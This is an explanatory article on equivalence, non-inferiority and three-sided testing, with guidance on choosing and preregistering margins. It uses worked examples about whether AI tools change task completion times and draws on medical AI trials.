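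In 1992 the FDA made the 90% confidence interval its standard for bioequivalence. The interval for the ratio of the two products' average absorption must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. Most regulators still require this, according to *Switching Design for Assessment of Interchangeability in Biosimilar Studies*. One trial of a nitroglycerin spray, *Pharmacokinetics and safety of highly variable nitroglycerin lingual spray (NLS)*, used those limits with a one-sided 5% level. With 56 participants, it had about 90% power to show equivalence if the two sprays did not differ.

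Berger and Senn disagree about much of the theory, but both think regulators are inconsistent about error rates. When a company tests a new drug against a placebo, the FDA asks for a two-sided test at the 5% level. Since the agency would never approve a drug for being significantly worse than the placebo, its risk of approving a useless one is 2.5%. For generic drugs, it accepts a 5% risk. Someone who wants the stricter standard for AI tools can run each of the two tests at 2.5%, which is equivalent to requiring the 95% interval to lie inside the margin. The large office trial also passes at this level, because the upper end of its 95% interval is +2.6 minutes.

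Berger objects to describing equivalence tests through 90% intervals. The interval and TOST always agree for a difference between two averages, but Berger cites the statisticians Brown, Casella and Hwang, who call this agreement an "algebraic coincidence". Other researchers assumed that it held for other kinds of equivalence, and some of their tests were too strict and others too lenient. For a difference in average completion times, the interval still gives the right answer and is easier to read than two t statistics.

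### Four possible verdicts

Equivalence and statistical significance are separate questions, and a trial can give any combination of answers. The rows below all use the office trial's standard deviation of 10 minutes and margin of 3 minutes:

| People per group | Observed difference | 90% interval | p for zero difference | TOST p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +0.6 min | −1.05 to +2.25 | 0.55 | 0.008 | Equivalent, with no significant difference |
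| 5,000 | +0.6 min | +0.27 to +0.93 | 0.003 | below 0.001 | Significantly slower, and equivalent |
| 200 | +2.5 min | +0.85 to +4.15 | 0.01 | 0.31 | Significantly slower, and not shown to be equivalent |
| 20 | +0.6 min | −4.7 to +5.9 | 0.85 | 0.23 | Inconclusive |

A result can be both "significantly slower" and "equivalent" without contradiction. With 5,000 people per group, the researchers can be confident that AI slows people down, but by much less than 3 minutes. If 3 minutes is the smallest slowdown that matters, this one is unimportant, and someone who read only the p-value of 0.003 might wrongly reject the tool.

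A larger sample alone can change a trial's verdict. In *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, Lakens imagines researchers who tire people out by having them carry heavy boxes and want to check that this has not affected their mood. The average mood score is 0.32 points lower in the tired group, and the researchers have set a margin of 0.5 points. With 15 people per group, the result is inconclusive. With 200 per group and the same averages, the difference is statistically significant (p = .003), but TOST also rejects effects as large as the margin (p = .048).

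In the trial in the third row of the table, AI slows people down, but the interval runs from 0.85 to 4.15 minutes, so the slowdown could be either trivial or important. If the same trial had observed a difference of 6 minutes, the interval would have run from about 4.4 to 7.6, and the researchers could have concluded that the slowdown was larger than the margin. Lakens calls this a minimum effect test. It uses the same t test against +3 minutes, but tests whether the difference is above that value instead of below it.

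The choice of margin can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. The Korean colonoscopy study found that detection software added about 30 seconds to inspection, with a 90% interval of roughly 20 to 40 seconds. The German trial found an increase of about 5 seconds, with a 90% interval of roughly −18 to +28. With a margin of 1 minute, both studies would show equivalence, although the Korean study would also show a significant slowdown. With a margin of 20 seconds, the Korean study would show a slowdown without equivalence, and the German trial would be inconclusive.

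### Whether TOST adds anything to the interval

Researchers can compare the 90% interval with the margin instead of running TOST, because both methods give the same result. Schuirmann acknowledged from the start that TOST was "operationally identical" to this comparison, which the statistician Wilfred Westlake had already recommended. Lakens also tells readers that they can use the interval instead of the p-values.

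The objection is right about the arithmetic, and a paper that reports an interval and a margin can omit the TOST p-value without losing anything. The margin is what matters, and TOST requires one, whereas several of the colonoscopy reviews judged the added time without stating one. If researchers choose the margin before they see the data, they also know how often the procedure will lead to a wrong conclusion.

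Readers need the 90% confidence interval as well as a result such as "TOST p = 0.008". A manager who thinks even a 2-minute slowdown would be too much can check whether the interval excludes a slowdown that large, but can't tell directly from the p-value for the 3-minute margin.

Lakens therefore recommends stating the margin wherever the conclusion appears, including in the abstract, and avoiding vague words such as "similar" and "comparable". For the office trial, a better summary would be "We rejected average differences of 3 minutes or more in either direction (90% interval −1.05 to +2.25 minutes)." This wording also avoids suggesting that AI has no effect.

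### Whether TOST is too strict in small trials

TOST limits the rate of false conclusions of equivalence to 5%, but in small or noisy trials the actual rate is far lower. With 20 people per group, the office trial would almost never pass if AI truly added exactly 3 minutes, so its error rate is practically zero. Berger and J. C. Hsu argued in *Bioequivalence Trials, Intersection-Union Tests and Equivalence Confidence Sets* (1996) that this wastes power. A better-designed test could use more of the 5% allowance to detect equivalence more often.

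Hauck and Anderson had already tried to do this by subtracting one of the two p-values from the other and concluding equivalence if the gap was below 0.05. Schuirmann pointed out that a study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40 would then pass with a p-value of 0.04, although it had failed badly to rule out a large difference in either direction. In the office trial, with 20 people per group, the p-values are 0.13 and 0.23, and the gap of about 0.10 is too large to pass. With two people per group and the same averages and standard deviations, the p-values would be about 0.38 and 0.42, and the trial would pass. Schuirmann rejected the method, arguing that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study" and that such a study should have no chance of showing equivalence.

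Berger and Hsu's tests keep the error rate at 5%, which Hauck and Anderson's method does not always do. But they too can lead to a conclusion of equivalence when the observed difference is outside the margin. In the 2014 exchange, Berger accepts that this is counterintuitive, but says that the theory is sound and that a modified version avoids the problem while still having more power than TOST. Senn replies that concluding equivalence from such a result could make sense if people were already almost sure that two products were equivalent and could run only one tiny, nearly free study to check. He cannot think of a realistic case like this.

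For claims about AI and time, TOST's strictness seems an acceptable drawback because it discourages very small trials. The strictness also diminishes quickly as trials become more precise. Schuirmann calculated that TOST's actual error rate is practically 5% once the margin extends about two and a half to three standard errors on each side of zero. The office trial reaches that point with 200 people per group. According to *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, TOST remains the most common way to assess equivalence between two groups, even though more powerful tests exist.

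### What a failed test leaves open

Failing TOST does not show that AI makes a meaningful difference to time. Concluding that it does is the same mistake as taking a non-significant difference as proof of equal times. Schuirmann says that a study that does not reject the hypothesis of a large difference has only failed to show equivalence. A later study of the same products could still show equivalence.

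A trial can fail to show equivalence even when the observed difference is well inside the margin. In Lakens's mood example with 15 people per group, the difference was −0.32 points and the margin was 0.5, but the 90% interval ran from −0.99 to +0.35. The interval extended below −0.5, so the researchers could not rule out a meaningful drop in mood. It also included zero, so they could not show that mood had dropped at all.

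They could, however, rule out an improvement of half a point or more (p = .02), so only one of the two tests had failed. In a trial of an AI tool, the failed test might be the one meant to rule out a large speedup, which would matter little to someone who only wants to know whether the tool slows people down.

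## Equivalence and "not slower" are different claims

A tool can fail an equivalence test because it saves too much time. Suppose the large office trial, with 200 people per group, had found that people took 21.0 minutes with AI and 30.0 without, a 30% reduction. The 90% confidence interval for the difference would run from −10.65 to −7.35 minutes. That interval lies entirely outside a margin of 3 minutes in either direction, so the times would not be equivalent, even though the tool would have made people faster.

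"AI does not slow people down" is a claim about one direction. To support it, researchers need only the half of TOST that rejects slowdowns as large as the margin, not the half that rejects large speedups. Statisticians call this kind of claim non-inferiority, a term from drug trials meant to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) points out that the new drug might be better, which would make it non-inferior but not equivalent. The European Medicines Agency's *Points to Consider on Switching Between Superiority and Non-Inferiority* (2000) warns that some people mistakenly describe non-inferiority trials as equivalence trials, and even design them that way.

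### The test for non-inferiority

Let δ be the true difference in average time, AI minus control, and Δ the margin. The two hypotheses are:

- null hypothesis: δ ≥ Δ (AI slows people down by the margin or more)
- alternative: δ < Δ (AI slows people down by less than the margin, makes no difference or speeds them up)

The test statistic, t, is the same one TOST uses to rule out a slowdown of Δ or more. Researchers conclude non-inferiority if t is far enough below zero or, equivalently, if the upper end of the confidence interval is below Δ, wherever the lower end falls. For the tool that saves 9 minutes, t = (−9 − 3) / 1.0 = −12, so it passes easily.

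The non-inferiority test is easier to pass than TOST, especially for a tool that saves time. With 200 people per group, a 3-minute margin and a 5% error rate, a tool that makes no difference has about a 91% chance of passing the non-inferiority test and an 82% chance of passing TOST. If the tool saves 2 minutes, its chance of passing the non-inferiority test rises to over 99%, but its chance of passing TOST falls to about 26%.

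Even the small office trial could show non-inferiority, although it could never pass TOST. With 20 people per group, the AI group would have to be at least 2.3 minutes faster to show it, which would happen a little under a quarter of the time if AI made no difference. If AI truly added 3 minutes, only 5% of such trials would pass, so the error rate still holds.

"Non-inferior" is a weaker claim than it sounds. In the office trial with 5,000 people per group, AI was non-inferior within a 3-minute margin even though it was significantly slower. The FDA's illustrations of possible results include this case, and it notes that the new drug is then "actually inferior" even though it meets the standard. Someone who reads only that a tool was "non-inferior on time" would not know that it had slowed people down.

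When giving patients a placebo would be unethical, a non-inferiority trial is usually meant to show that a new drug works at all. Researchers compare it with an established drug and infer that it would have beaten a placebo, which is valid only if the established drug worked as well in this trial as in earlier ones. A trial that times people with and without AI needs no such inference, because the control group works without AI. It is closer to a test of what EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) calls non-inferior safety, meaning that a treatment does not raise the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount. Such a test can compare the treatment with no treatment, and lost time is much like a side effect of an AI tool.

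### Error rates of 5% and 2.5%

Researchers who test for non-inferiority follow one of two conventions. Some accept a 5% risk of passing a tool that slows people down by the full margin, so they compare the margin with the upper end of the 90% interval. Others accept only a 2.5% risk and use the upper end of the 95% interval.

Bioequivalence studies normally use a 90% interval. For other clinical trials, the EMEA recommended 95% intervals whatever the objective, partly so that the test and the reported interval would always agree. A two-sided 95% interval corresponds to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, which the FDA also uses for non-inferiority. The EMA draft applies that level to both non-inferiority and equivalence, but does not cover bioequivalence.

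The choice between a 90% and a 95% interval can change the result. If the observed slowdown in the large office trial had been 1.2 minutes, t would be −1.8 and the one-sided p-value about 0.036. The upper end of the 90% interval would be +2.85 minutes, inside the margin, but the upper end of the 95% interval would be +3.17, outside it. Because the tool would pass only with the 90% interval, researchers should choose a convention before they see the data and report which they used. The stricter convention requires about 27% more people for 80% power, if AI truly makes no difference.

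The 95% interval is the better choice for researchers who also hope to show that AI saves time. With the 90% interval, they could announce a speedup that is not significant in an ordinary two-sided test, with a p-value as high as 0.10. Under the EMA draft, researchers should also report both ends of the interval, even when only one end determines the result. For an AI tool, the lower end shows how much time it might save.

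### When equivalence is the right claim

Sometimes a large speedup is also a problem. Endoscopists who rush a colonoscopy may miss adenomas, so a hospital might want evidence that detection software makes the examination neither much longer nor much shorter. The same applies to any task where unusually fast work could mean that people are accepting the AI's suggestions without checking them.

Equivalence also matters when researchers want to know why AI improved the quality of people's work. In the trial of GPT-4 on management decisions, physicians with the model scored higher but also took longer, so the extra time to think may explain their higher scores. If the two groups had taken about the same time, that explanation would be much less plausible.

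Non-inferiority would be enough to answer that objection if extra time can only improve the work, because spending less time could not then explain the AI group's higher scores. But researchers who want to know how large the gain would be at equal times need to rule out a large time difference in either direction. If the AI group finished much sooner, its scores might understate how much the tool would help people who used the full time. The margin here depends on how large a time difference would affect the scores, which may be smaller than the slowdown a manager would tolerate.

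The EMEA notes that the two margins need not be the same size. For example, a hospital might want to rule out examinations that are 2 minutes longer or 30 seconds shorter.

### Three-sided testing

A failed TOST doesn't distinguish between a large difference and an imprecise estimate. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, recommend a method that does. Goeman, Solari and Stijnen developed it for medical statistics in 2010. Three-sided testing asks whether the true difference is below the lower margin, between the margins or above the upper one. With a 3-minute margin and an error rate of 5%, the possible verdicts are:

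- AI saves more than 3 minutes, if the 95% interval lies entirely below −3
- the times are equivalent, if the 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and +3
- AI adds more than 3 minutes, if the 95% interval lies entirely above +3
- inconclusive, in every other case

Isager and Fitzgerald illustrate the method with a company that tests the sales tactic of telling clients that the medium-sized package is the most popular. The company considers a change of less than $10,000 in a branch's monthly sales unimportant, and the standard error is $3,000. If branches that use the tactic sell $18,000 more, the 95% interval runs from about $12,100 to $23,900, and the company makes the tactic compulsory. If they sell $4,500 more, the 90% interval stays within $10,000 of zero, and branches can choose for themselves.

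If they sell $15,500 less, the result is inconclusive, because the 95% interval runs from a loss of about $21,400 to one of $9,600. A single one-sided test at the 5% level would have supported the conclusion that the loss exceeds $10,000 (p = 0.03), but three-sided testing requires a p-value below 0.025. The company in the example keeps collecting data until it reaches a conclusion. A real company would have to plan this in advance, because repeatedly testing the data raises the risk of a false conclusion.

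The extra verdicts do not make it harder to show equivalence. Suppose AI truly adds 3 minutes or more. The researchers could wrongly conclude that the times are equivalent or that AI saves more than 3 minutes. Either mistake requires an observed difference at least 1.65 standard errors below +3, so the chance of making one or the other is at most 5%. Allowing the second verdict therefore doesn't raise the overall risk, and the researchers can still run the equivalence test at the 5% level.

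If the true difference is inside the margins, the researchers could wrongly find a large speedup or a large slowdown. They can't find both at once, so the risk of making either mistake is the sum of the two risks. Three-sided testing limits each risk to 2.5% and the total to 5%, as an ordinary two-sided test does.

"Inconclusive" can mislead someone who only wants to know whether AI slows people down. If the large office trial had found that AI saved 2.2 minutes, the 95% interval would run from −4.2 to −0.2. The result would be inconclusive because the saving might be more or less than 3 minutes, but the interval would rule out a slowdown. When the direction matters, Isager and Fitzgerald suggest adding an ordinary two-sided test against zero, which requires no further correction. Here, that test would show that AI saved time.

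### From "not slower" to "faster"

Researchers who have shown non-inferiority can then use the same interval to test whether AI is faster, known in drug trials as a superiority test. If the interval's upper end is below the margin, AI is non-inferior. If the upper end is also below zero, AI is faster.

Although this involves two tests, the overall risk of a false claim stays at 2.5% if each test uses that rate. If AI slows people down by the margin or more, the researchers can make a false claim only if they pass the first test, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. If AI slows people down by less than the margin or makes no difference, the claim of non-inferiority is true. The only false claim they could then make is that AI speeds people up, and the second test limits that risk to 2.5%.

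The EMEA accepted this step in a 2000 paper without asking researchers to have planned it. In the draft meant to replace that paper, the EMA treats a test of superiority as shrinking the margin to zero, and says researchers should do this only if they specified it in advance and included it in their plan for controlling errors. This matters most when a trial has several outcomes. For example, a team that measures both time and quality might plan to test first whether AI is non-inferior on time, then whether it improves quality, and finally whether it saves time, stopping at the first failure.

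Going the other way, from superiority to non-inferiority, is riskier. Many trials of AI tools look for a speedup, and researchers who don't find one may be tempted to claim that the tool at least does no harm. This claim can be statistically valid if they set a margin beforehand, but the FDA does not accept non-inferiority claims based on a margin chosen after the results are known. The simplest precaution is to state a margin for slowdowns in every trial that looks for a speedup. Researchers who didn't can still report the interval and let readers apply their own margins.

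### Two studies of accuracy

Two recent medical studies applied these rules to accuracy instead of time. Higher accuracy is better, so the signs are reversed, and AI is non-inferior if the lower end of the interval for AI accuracy minus human accuracy is above the negative of the margin.

In British breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram. Others arbitrate when the two disagree or, at some centres, whenever either reader wants to recall the woman for more tests. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with a Google AI system on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two centres. Twenty-two specialists, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that needed it. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points and a one-sided error rate of 2.5%,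 and planned to test for superiority if AI proved non-inferior.

The researchers compared sensitivity, the share of cancers that led to a recall, and specificity, the share of women without cancer who were not recalled. With AI, sensitivity was 1.2 points higher (−0.7 to 3.2) and specificity 0.3 points higher (0.0 to 0.6). The lower ends of both intervals are far above −5, so AI was non-inferior on both measures, meaning that it was not worse by 5 points or more. They reported superiority only for specificity at one of the two centres, where the difference was 0.7 points (0.3 to 1.1, P = .006).

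The intervals are more reassuring than the test result. A 5-point loss of specificity would have been serious, because it would have raised the share of healthy women recalled from 3.5% to 8.5%. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used a smaller margin for specificity. The wider margin made no difference here, because the data exclude almost any loss.

The study did not test whether AI saved time. AI halved the number of mammograms that people had to read, apart from those it could not process, but arbitrations rose by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimated the effect on reading time by assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

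Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, also used a 5-point margin, but their AI system passed on only one measure. They tested how well the system and emergency physicians at a Korean hospital recognised a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment, using the same recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The AI's sensitivity was 96.7%, against 68.3% for the physicians, and its specificity was 75.9%, against their 84.5%. The lower end of the reported interval was −2.5 points for sensitivity, which is within the margin, and −10.7 for specificity, which is outside it.

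These intervals cannot be right, because they do not fit the paper's own counts of 60 recordings with such a heart attack and 58 without. Based on those counts, the lower end should be about +15 points or higher for sensitivity and −16 or lower for specificity, depending on how often AI and the physicians misread the same recordings. The correction changes neither conclusion about non-inferiority. One of the paper's tables marks non-inferiority as "confirmed" for specificity, but the text correctly says that it was not.

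The AI's high sensitivity cannot make up for its failure on specificity, because more false alarms may send patients for treatment they do not need. Similarly, a tool that is non-inferior on time could still make people's work worse, so researchers have to test time and quality separately.

### What each result allows researchers to say

The table applies a 3-minute margin to possible results of the office trial, using the 95% interval for each. Only the first row supports the claim, with no margin stated, that AI does not slow people down on average.

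| Position of the interval | Example (AI minus control) | What the researchers can say |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely below zero | −4.2 to −0.2 min | "People were faster with AI on average." |
| Includes zero, with only the lower end outside the margins | −3.5 to +0.5 min | "AI did not slow people down by 3 minutes or more. It may have saved more than 3 minutes." |
| Includes zero, with both ends inside the margins | −1.4 to +2.6 min | "Average times with and without AI differed by less than 3 minutes." |
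| Includes zero and crosses +3 | −5.8 to +7.0 min | "We could not rule out a slowdown of 3 minutes or more." |
| Entirely above zero and below +3 | +0.2 to +1.0 min | "AI slowed people down, but by less than 3 minutes on average." |
| Entirely above zero and crosses +3 | +0.5 to +4.5 min | "AI slowed people down, possibly by more than 3 minutes." |
| Entirely above +3 | +4.0 to +8.0 min | "AI slowed people down by more than 3 minutes on average." |

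## How the margin is chosen

A claim of equivalence means little until readers know the margin. The large office trial, with 200 people per group, shows equivalence with a margin of 3 minutes but not with a margin of 2. With a margin of 10 minutes, a trial of that size would more often than not show equivalence even if the tool added 8 minutes to a 30-minute task.

The margin depends on how much a delay matters to the people involved, so it cannot be calculated from the trial's own data. Researchers have to justify it on other grounds, and many do not. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* (2024) found a justification for the margin in 54% of 114 trials, and none in another 21% whose documents were detailed enough to have included one. Researchers usually justified the margin as a difference too small to matter clinically, often after consulting clinicians or patients. *Non-Inferiority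 Trials* (2024), a systematic review of published trials, also found a justification in only about half, up from 30–45% in earlier reviews.

### A regulator's convention

Regulators hold all drug companies to the same bioequivalence limits, 80% and 125%, rather than letting each company choose its own margin. Although the limits are not equally far from 100%, each is the reciprocal of the other. If product A delivers 80% as much of the drug as product B, then B delivers 125% as much as A. With limits of 80% and 120%, A could pass when compared with B while B failed when compared with A, on the same data. On a logarithmic scale, which statisticians normally use for ratios, the regulators' limits are equally far from "no difference", at −0.223 and +0.223.

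Nobody can adjust a fixed convention to suit a result, but this one reflects a judgement about drugs, and regulators tighten it for drugs with a narrow gap between an effective dose and a harmful one. Applied to completion times, it would allow a 30-minute task to take from 24 to 37.5 minutes. At the upper limit, someone who used to finish 16 tasks in an eight-hour day would finish fewer than 13. That may be acceptable for some kinds of work, but it can't be inferred from a standard for drugs.

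### What a delay costs

A more direct method compares the time a tool adds to a task with the time it saves elsewhere. If an AI tool prevents one error in every 50 office tasks, and each error takes 60 minutes to fix, it saves an average of 60 / 50 = 1.2 minutes per task. A delay of up to 1.2 minutes, or 4% of a 30-minute task, therefore causes no net loss of time.

With that margin of 1.2 minutes, the large office trial would not pass, because its interval extends to +2.25 minutes. If AI truly made no difference to time, researchers would need about 860 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a slowdown that large. Margins based on real costs often require samples of this size.

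A delay of 1.2 minutes is the break-even point, where the tool brings no net benefit, so a manager who also has to pay for licences and training should choose a smaller margin. The error rate is also uncertain. If AI prevents only one error in 100 tasks, the break-even delay falls to 0.6 minutes. Researchers can allow for this by using a cautious estimate of the benefit. They could also count the time spent correcting errors as part of each task and test the total, so that one interval reflects the uncertainty about both the delay and the errors.

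*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, the textbook chapter by Lakens, gives an example from road safety. Cognitive training for drivers over 75 cost $247.50 per person, the probability of an accident was 0.071, and an accident cost $22,000. The researchers calculated that training every driver would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of a collision by 25%. These three figures alone give a break-even reduction of about 16%. The researchers' threshold may be higher because they also considered training only some drivers after a screening test. A margin based on costs depends on the alternative, which for an AI tool might be a cheaper checklist.

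### A slower way to find aneurysms

A slowdown is harder to weigh against the benefit of AI assistance when that benefit is itself in doubt. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025) tested software that outlines possible aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst and kill. Two radiologists each read the same 100 brain scans with and without the software, about 40 days apart. With the software, the junior radiologist's median reading time rose from 107 to 122 seconds (14%), and the senior radiologist's from 89 to 103 seconds (16%). Both increases were statistically significant. Di Noto and colleagues attribute them to the extra image the radiologists had to check and to the software's false alarms, which averaged 1.62 per scan.

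The study set no margin for time. A 10% margin would have been about 11 seconds for the junior radiologist and 9 for the senior one, and both observed slowdowns were larger than that. A 20% margin would have been 21 and 18 seconds, and both slowdowns were smaller than that, but without a confidence interval we can't tell whether the test would have passed for either radiologist.

Whether a 20% margin is defensible depends on what the radiologists gained from AI. The senior radiologist found 87% of the 47 aneurysms both with and without AI, and with AI also reported an aneurysm in a healthy patient, so no observed benefit offset the extra 14 seconds.

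The junior radiologist found 83% of the aneurysms with AI and 78% without, a gain of two aneurysms, but also gave false alarms for two more healthy patients. If the gain were real, it would be well worth 15 seconds per scan, and even a margin well above 20% might be reasonable, but the evidence is too weak to tell whether it is real. The reported p-value of .59 implies that they found eight aneurysms only with AI and six only without it. The 95% interval for the change in detection then runs from about 11 percentage points worse to 20 points better.

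These accuracy results do not justify a 20% margin for either radiologist. A 10% margin is easier to defend, as a limit on the disruption a hospital would tolerate while it finds out whether the software helps. Di Noto and colleagues say an acceptable threshold is hard to set because it depends on the clinical context, including how much time radiologists are willing to spend dismissing false alarms. They were less careful about accuracy. They predicted that the senior radiologist's detection rate would be "statistically equivalent" with and without AI, but they used an ordinary test for a difference and set no margin.

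### What people notice or act on

Some effects matter only if people can perceive them. Lakens's chapter describes a study of whether women's faces redden during the fertile part of their cycle as a signal to men. The 22 women's skin did redden, but by less than the naked eye can detect, so the change could not have worked as a signal. The natural margin in that study was the smallest difference that people can detect.

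Researchers can also base the margin on how much change people notice, which psychologists call an anchor-based method. In one study, participants completed a mood questionnaire twice, several days apart, and said whether their mood had changed. Among those who said it had changed "a little", the average change on a 5-point scale was 0.26 points for positive mood and 0.28 for negative mood. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* therefore suggests a margin of about 0.3 points. For an AI tool, researchers could time people with and without it, ask how it affected their speed, and use the average slowdown among those who felt "a little slower" as the margin.

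Setting the margin at the smallest difference people notice works poorly for time. The developers in METR's experiment failed to notice a slowdown of about 20%, so a margin set this way would have been even larger. Small unnoticed delays also add up. An extra 2 minutes on each of 16 tasks takes over half an hour from the working day.

A better approach is to base the margin on the delay that would change someone's decision. Before a trial, researchers could ask managers how large a slowdown in their staff's work would lead them to stop paying for the tool. The answers will vary, and a margin taken from a single enthusiastic manager may be too wide. Statisticians working on drug trials have proposed surveying a representative group of experts and including the spread of their answers in the uncertainty of the final result.

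### What an earlier study could have detected

Researchers who repeat a study often have no agreed margin, because the original team never said what result would prove them wrong. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed setting the margin at the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. He called this the "small telescopes" approach. If an astronomer reports a planet seen through a small telescope, and a larger one doesn't show it, the report is in doubt, because the larger telescope should show anything visible through the smaller one.

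Suppose an earlier trial with 20 people per group had reported that AI slowed people down on the office task. With a standard deviation of 10 minutes, that trial would have had a 33% chance of detecting a slowdown of about 5 minutes. The large office trial rules out slowdowns above 2.25 minutes. The earlier trial would probably have missed any slowdown smaller than that, so the large trial contradicts its result.

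This method tests whether an earlier finding is credible, not whether a 5-minute delay is acceptable. The margin depends on the size of the earlier study, and a smaller study lets later researchers call a larger slowdown negligible. If the earlier study had included 200 people per group, the margin would have been about 1.5 minutes. The 33% is also arbitrary, as Lakens acknowledges.

The replication of the organic-food study used this method. The original study had 21 people per group and a 33% chance of detecting a difference of 0.48 standard deviations. Lakens converted that difference to a margin of 0.384 points, but with the reported standard deviation of 0.894, the margin should have been 0.43 points. The replication passes the equivalence test with either margin.

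Some researchers use a slightly larger margin, the smallest observed difference that could have been statistically significant in the earlier study. For the small office trial, that would be about 6.4 minutes.

### What the available sample can test

Lakens proposed in 2017 that researchers use the smallest margin their sample can test with adequate power when neither theory nor practical consequences suggest one. With 100 people per group and 80% power, that margin is 0.414 standard deviations in either direction. For the office task, this is 4.1 minutes, or 14% of the control group's time.

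A smaller sample gives a wider margin. With 20 people per group, the margin would be more than 9 minutes, almost a third of the task time. Widening the margin this way removes TOST's safeguard against small trials, which works only if the margin stays fixed as the sample shrinks.

The result can still be useful to other researchers. If 100 people per group are enough to rule out effects above 0.414 standard deviations, anyone looking for a smaller effect knows to recruit more people. Lakens's later textbook chapter fairly describes this kind of margin as answering a question about resources. Such a margin doesn't show whether a 4-minute delay is acceptable to users. Money may also influence margins less openly. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment* (2014) warns that researchers may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large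 trials.

### Standardised margins

Researchers often express a margin as a fraction of the standard deviation, a measure called Cohen's d. Psychologists conventionally describe a d of 0.2 as a small effect. A margin of d = 0.2 allows a slowdown of 2 minutes if completion times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and 4 minutes if the standard deviation is 20 minutes.

A delay of a given length matters equally in those two cases. Completion times might vary more in the second trial because it mixed short tasks with long ones, or because the timing was careless. Either way, a larger slowdown can count as unimportant in the noisier trial. A team that wanted a lenient margin could get one by adding a few unusually long tasks.

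The case for standardising is stronger in psychology, where different questionnaires use different scales. Lakens recommended it to psychologists in 2017 partly because it makes studies easier to compare and plan. The later chapter favours margins in the original units. It also points out that researchers have to convert d into raw units with the standard deviation they observe, so the margin varies by chance and the test is slightly biased. A margin for time needs no such conversion because it can be set in minutes, which are the same in every study.

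Drug regulators widen some limits for drugs whose absorption varies greatly, to as much as 69.84% and 143.19% for peak concentration. The usual defence is that patients already experience large variation between doses, so a modest shift in the average makes little difference to them. An individual worker might say the same about a 4-minute delay when tasks take anywhere from ten minutes to an hour, but an employer who pays for a thousand such tasks still loses about 67 hours.

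A standardised margin can also make a test impossible to pass. In *Blur Effects on User Performance in Target-Pointing Tasks*, Tomihari, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly people click on targets on a blurred screen. The study did not involve AI, but its outcome was completion time. The researchers predicted that enlarging the targets to compensate for the blur would make people about as fast as on a sharp screen. With enlarged targets, average time per click rose 5.6%, from 993 milliseconds without blur to 1,049 with the strongest blur. It rose 20.6% when the targets stayed the same size.

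One study ran 40 equivalence tests, comparing five levels of blur with a sharp screen for each of eight combinations of target size and distance. The margin for each test was 0.2 times the standard deviation of the participants' differences. None of the tests showed equivalence.

With only six participants, none of the equivalence tests could have passed. The standard error of an average difference is the standard deviation divided by √6, so a margin of 0.2 standard deviations extends only 0.2 × √6 = 0.49 standard errors on each side of zero. To pass a single test at the 5% level, the observed difference has to be at least 2.02 standard errors inside each edge, so even a difference of exactly zero would have failed. The researchers' correction for running 40 tests made the requirement stricter still.

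More careful measurement would not have helped, because reducing the standard deviation would have shrunk the margin by the same proportion. The study would have needed at least 70 participants to be able to pass any single test, and about 215 to have an 80% chance of passing it if blur made no difference. If the margin had been set in milliseconds, six very consistent participants might have been enough. Tomihari and colleagues suggest that the tests probably failed because the sample was small, and they do not treat the failures as evidence that blur still mattered. They also warn against reading their non-significant differences as evidence of similar times.

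### Setting the margin before seeing the data

The methods can give very different margins for the same task. The table shows the margins that five of them give for the large office trial, whose 90% interval is −1.05 to +2.25 minutes.

| Basis for the margin | Margin | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug regulators' 80–125% | −6 to +7.5 min | Yes |
| An earlier trial with 20 people per group | about 5 min | Yes |
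| What 100 people per group can test | 4.1 min | Yes |
| d = 0.2 | 2 min | No |
| Break-even cost of errors | 1.2 min | No |

Someone who has already seen the interval can choose a respectable-looking method for setting the margin that gives the preferred answer. Readers cannot tell from the paper whether this happened. Preregistration lets them check, because researchers publish the margin before collecting data, in a dated record that they cannot quietly change.

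Few medical researchers state their margin when they register a trial. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) examined non-inferiority trials on the main US register. Only 3.0% of 266 trials completed between 2010 and 2015 gave their margin at registration, compared with 9.2% of 327 trials first posted in 2022 and 2023. Nearly all published non-inferiority trials state a margin, but readers usually cannot confirm from the register that it was chosen in advance.

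The registration for a trial of an AI tool should state the margin in minutes or as a time ratio, the reason for choosing it, the confidence level, and whether the claim is equivalence or non-inferiority. It should also state how long the researchers expect the task to take without AI. The EMA draft warns that a margin set in advance may no longer be appropriate if the comparison group performs differently from what the researchers assumed. For example, a margin of 3 minutes is 10% of a 30-minute task, but 25% if the control group finishes in 12 minutes. Researchers could avoid this problem by registering the margin as a time ratio, or by registering one limit in minutes and another as a ratio and requiring the result to meet the stricter one.

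A margin set early is not necessarily a good one. *The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) compared AI agents that planned before repairing software with agents that started immediately, and measured the share of repairs that worked rather than anyone's time. The study's internal protocol set a margin of 10 percentage points, but the paper reports that the archived materials contain no rationale for it based on deployment cost or statistical power.

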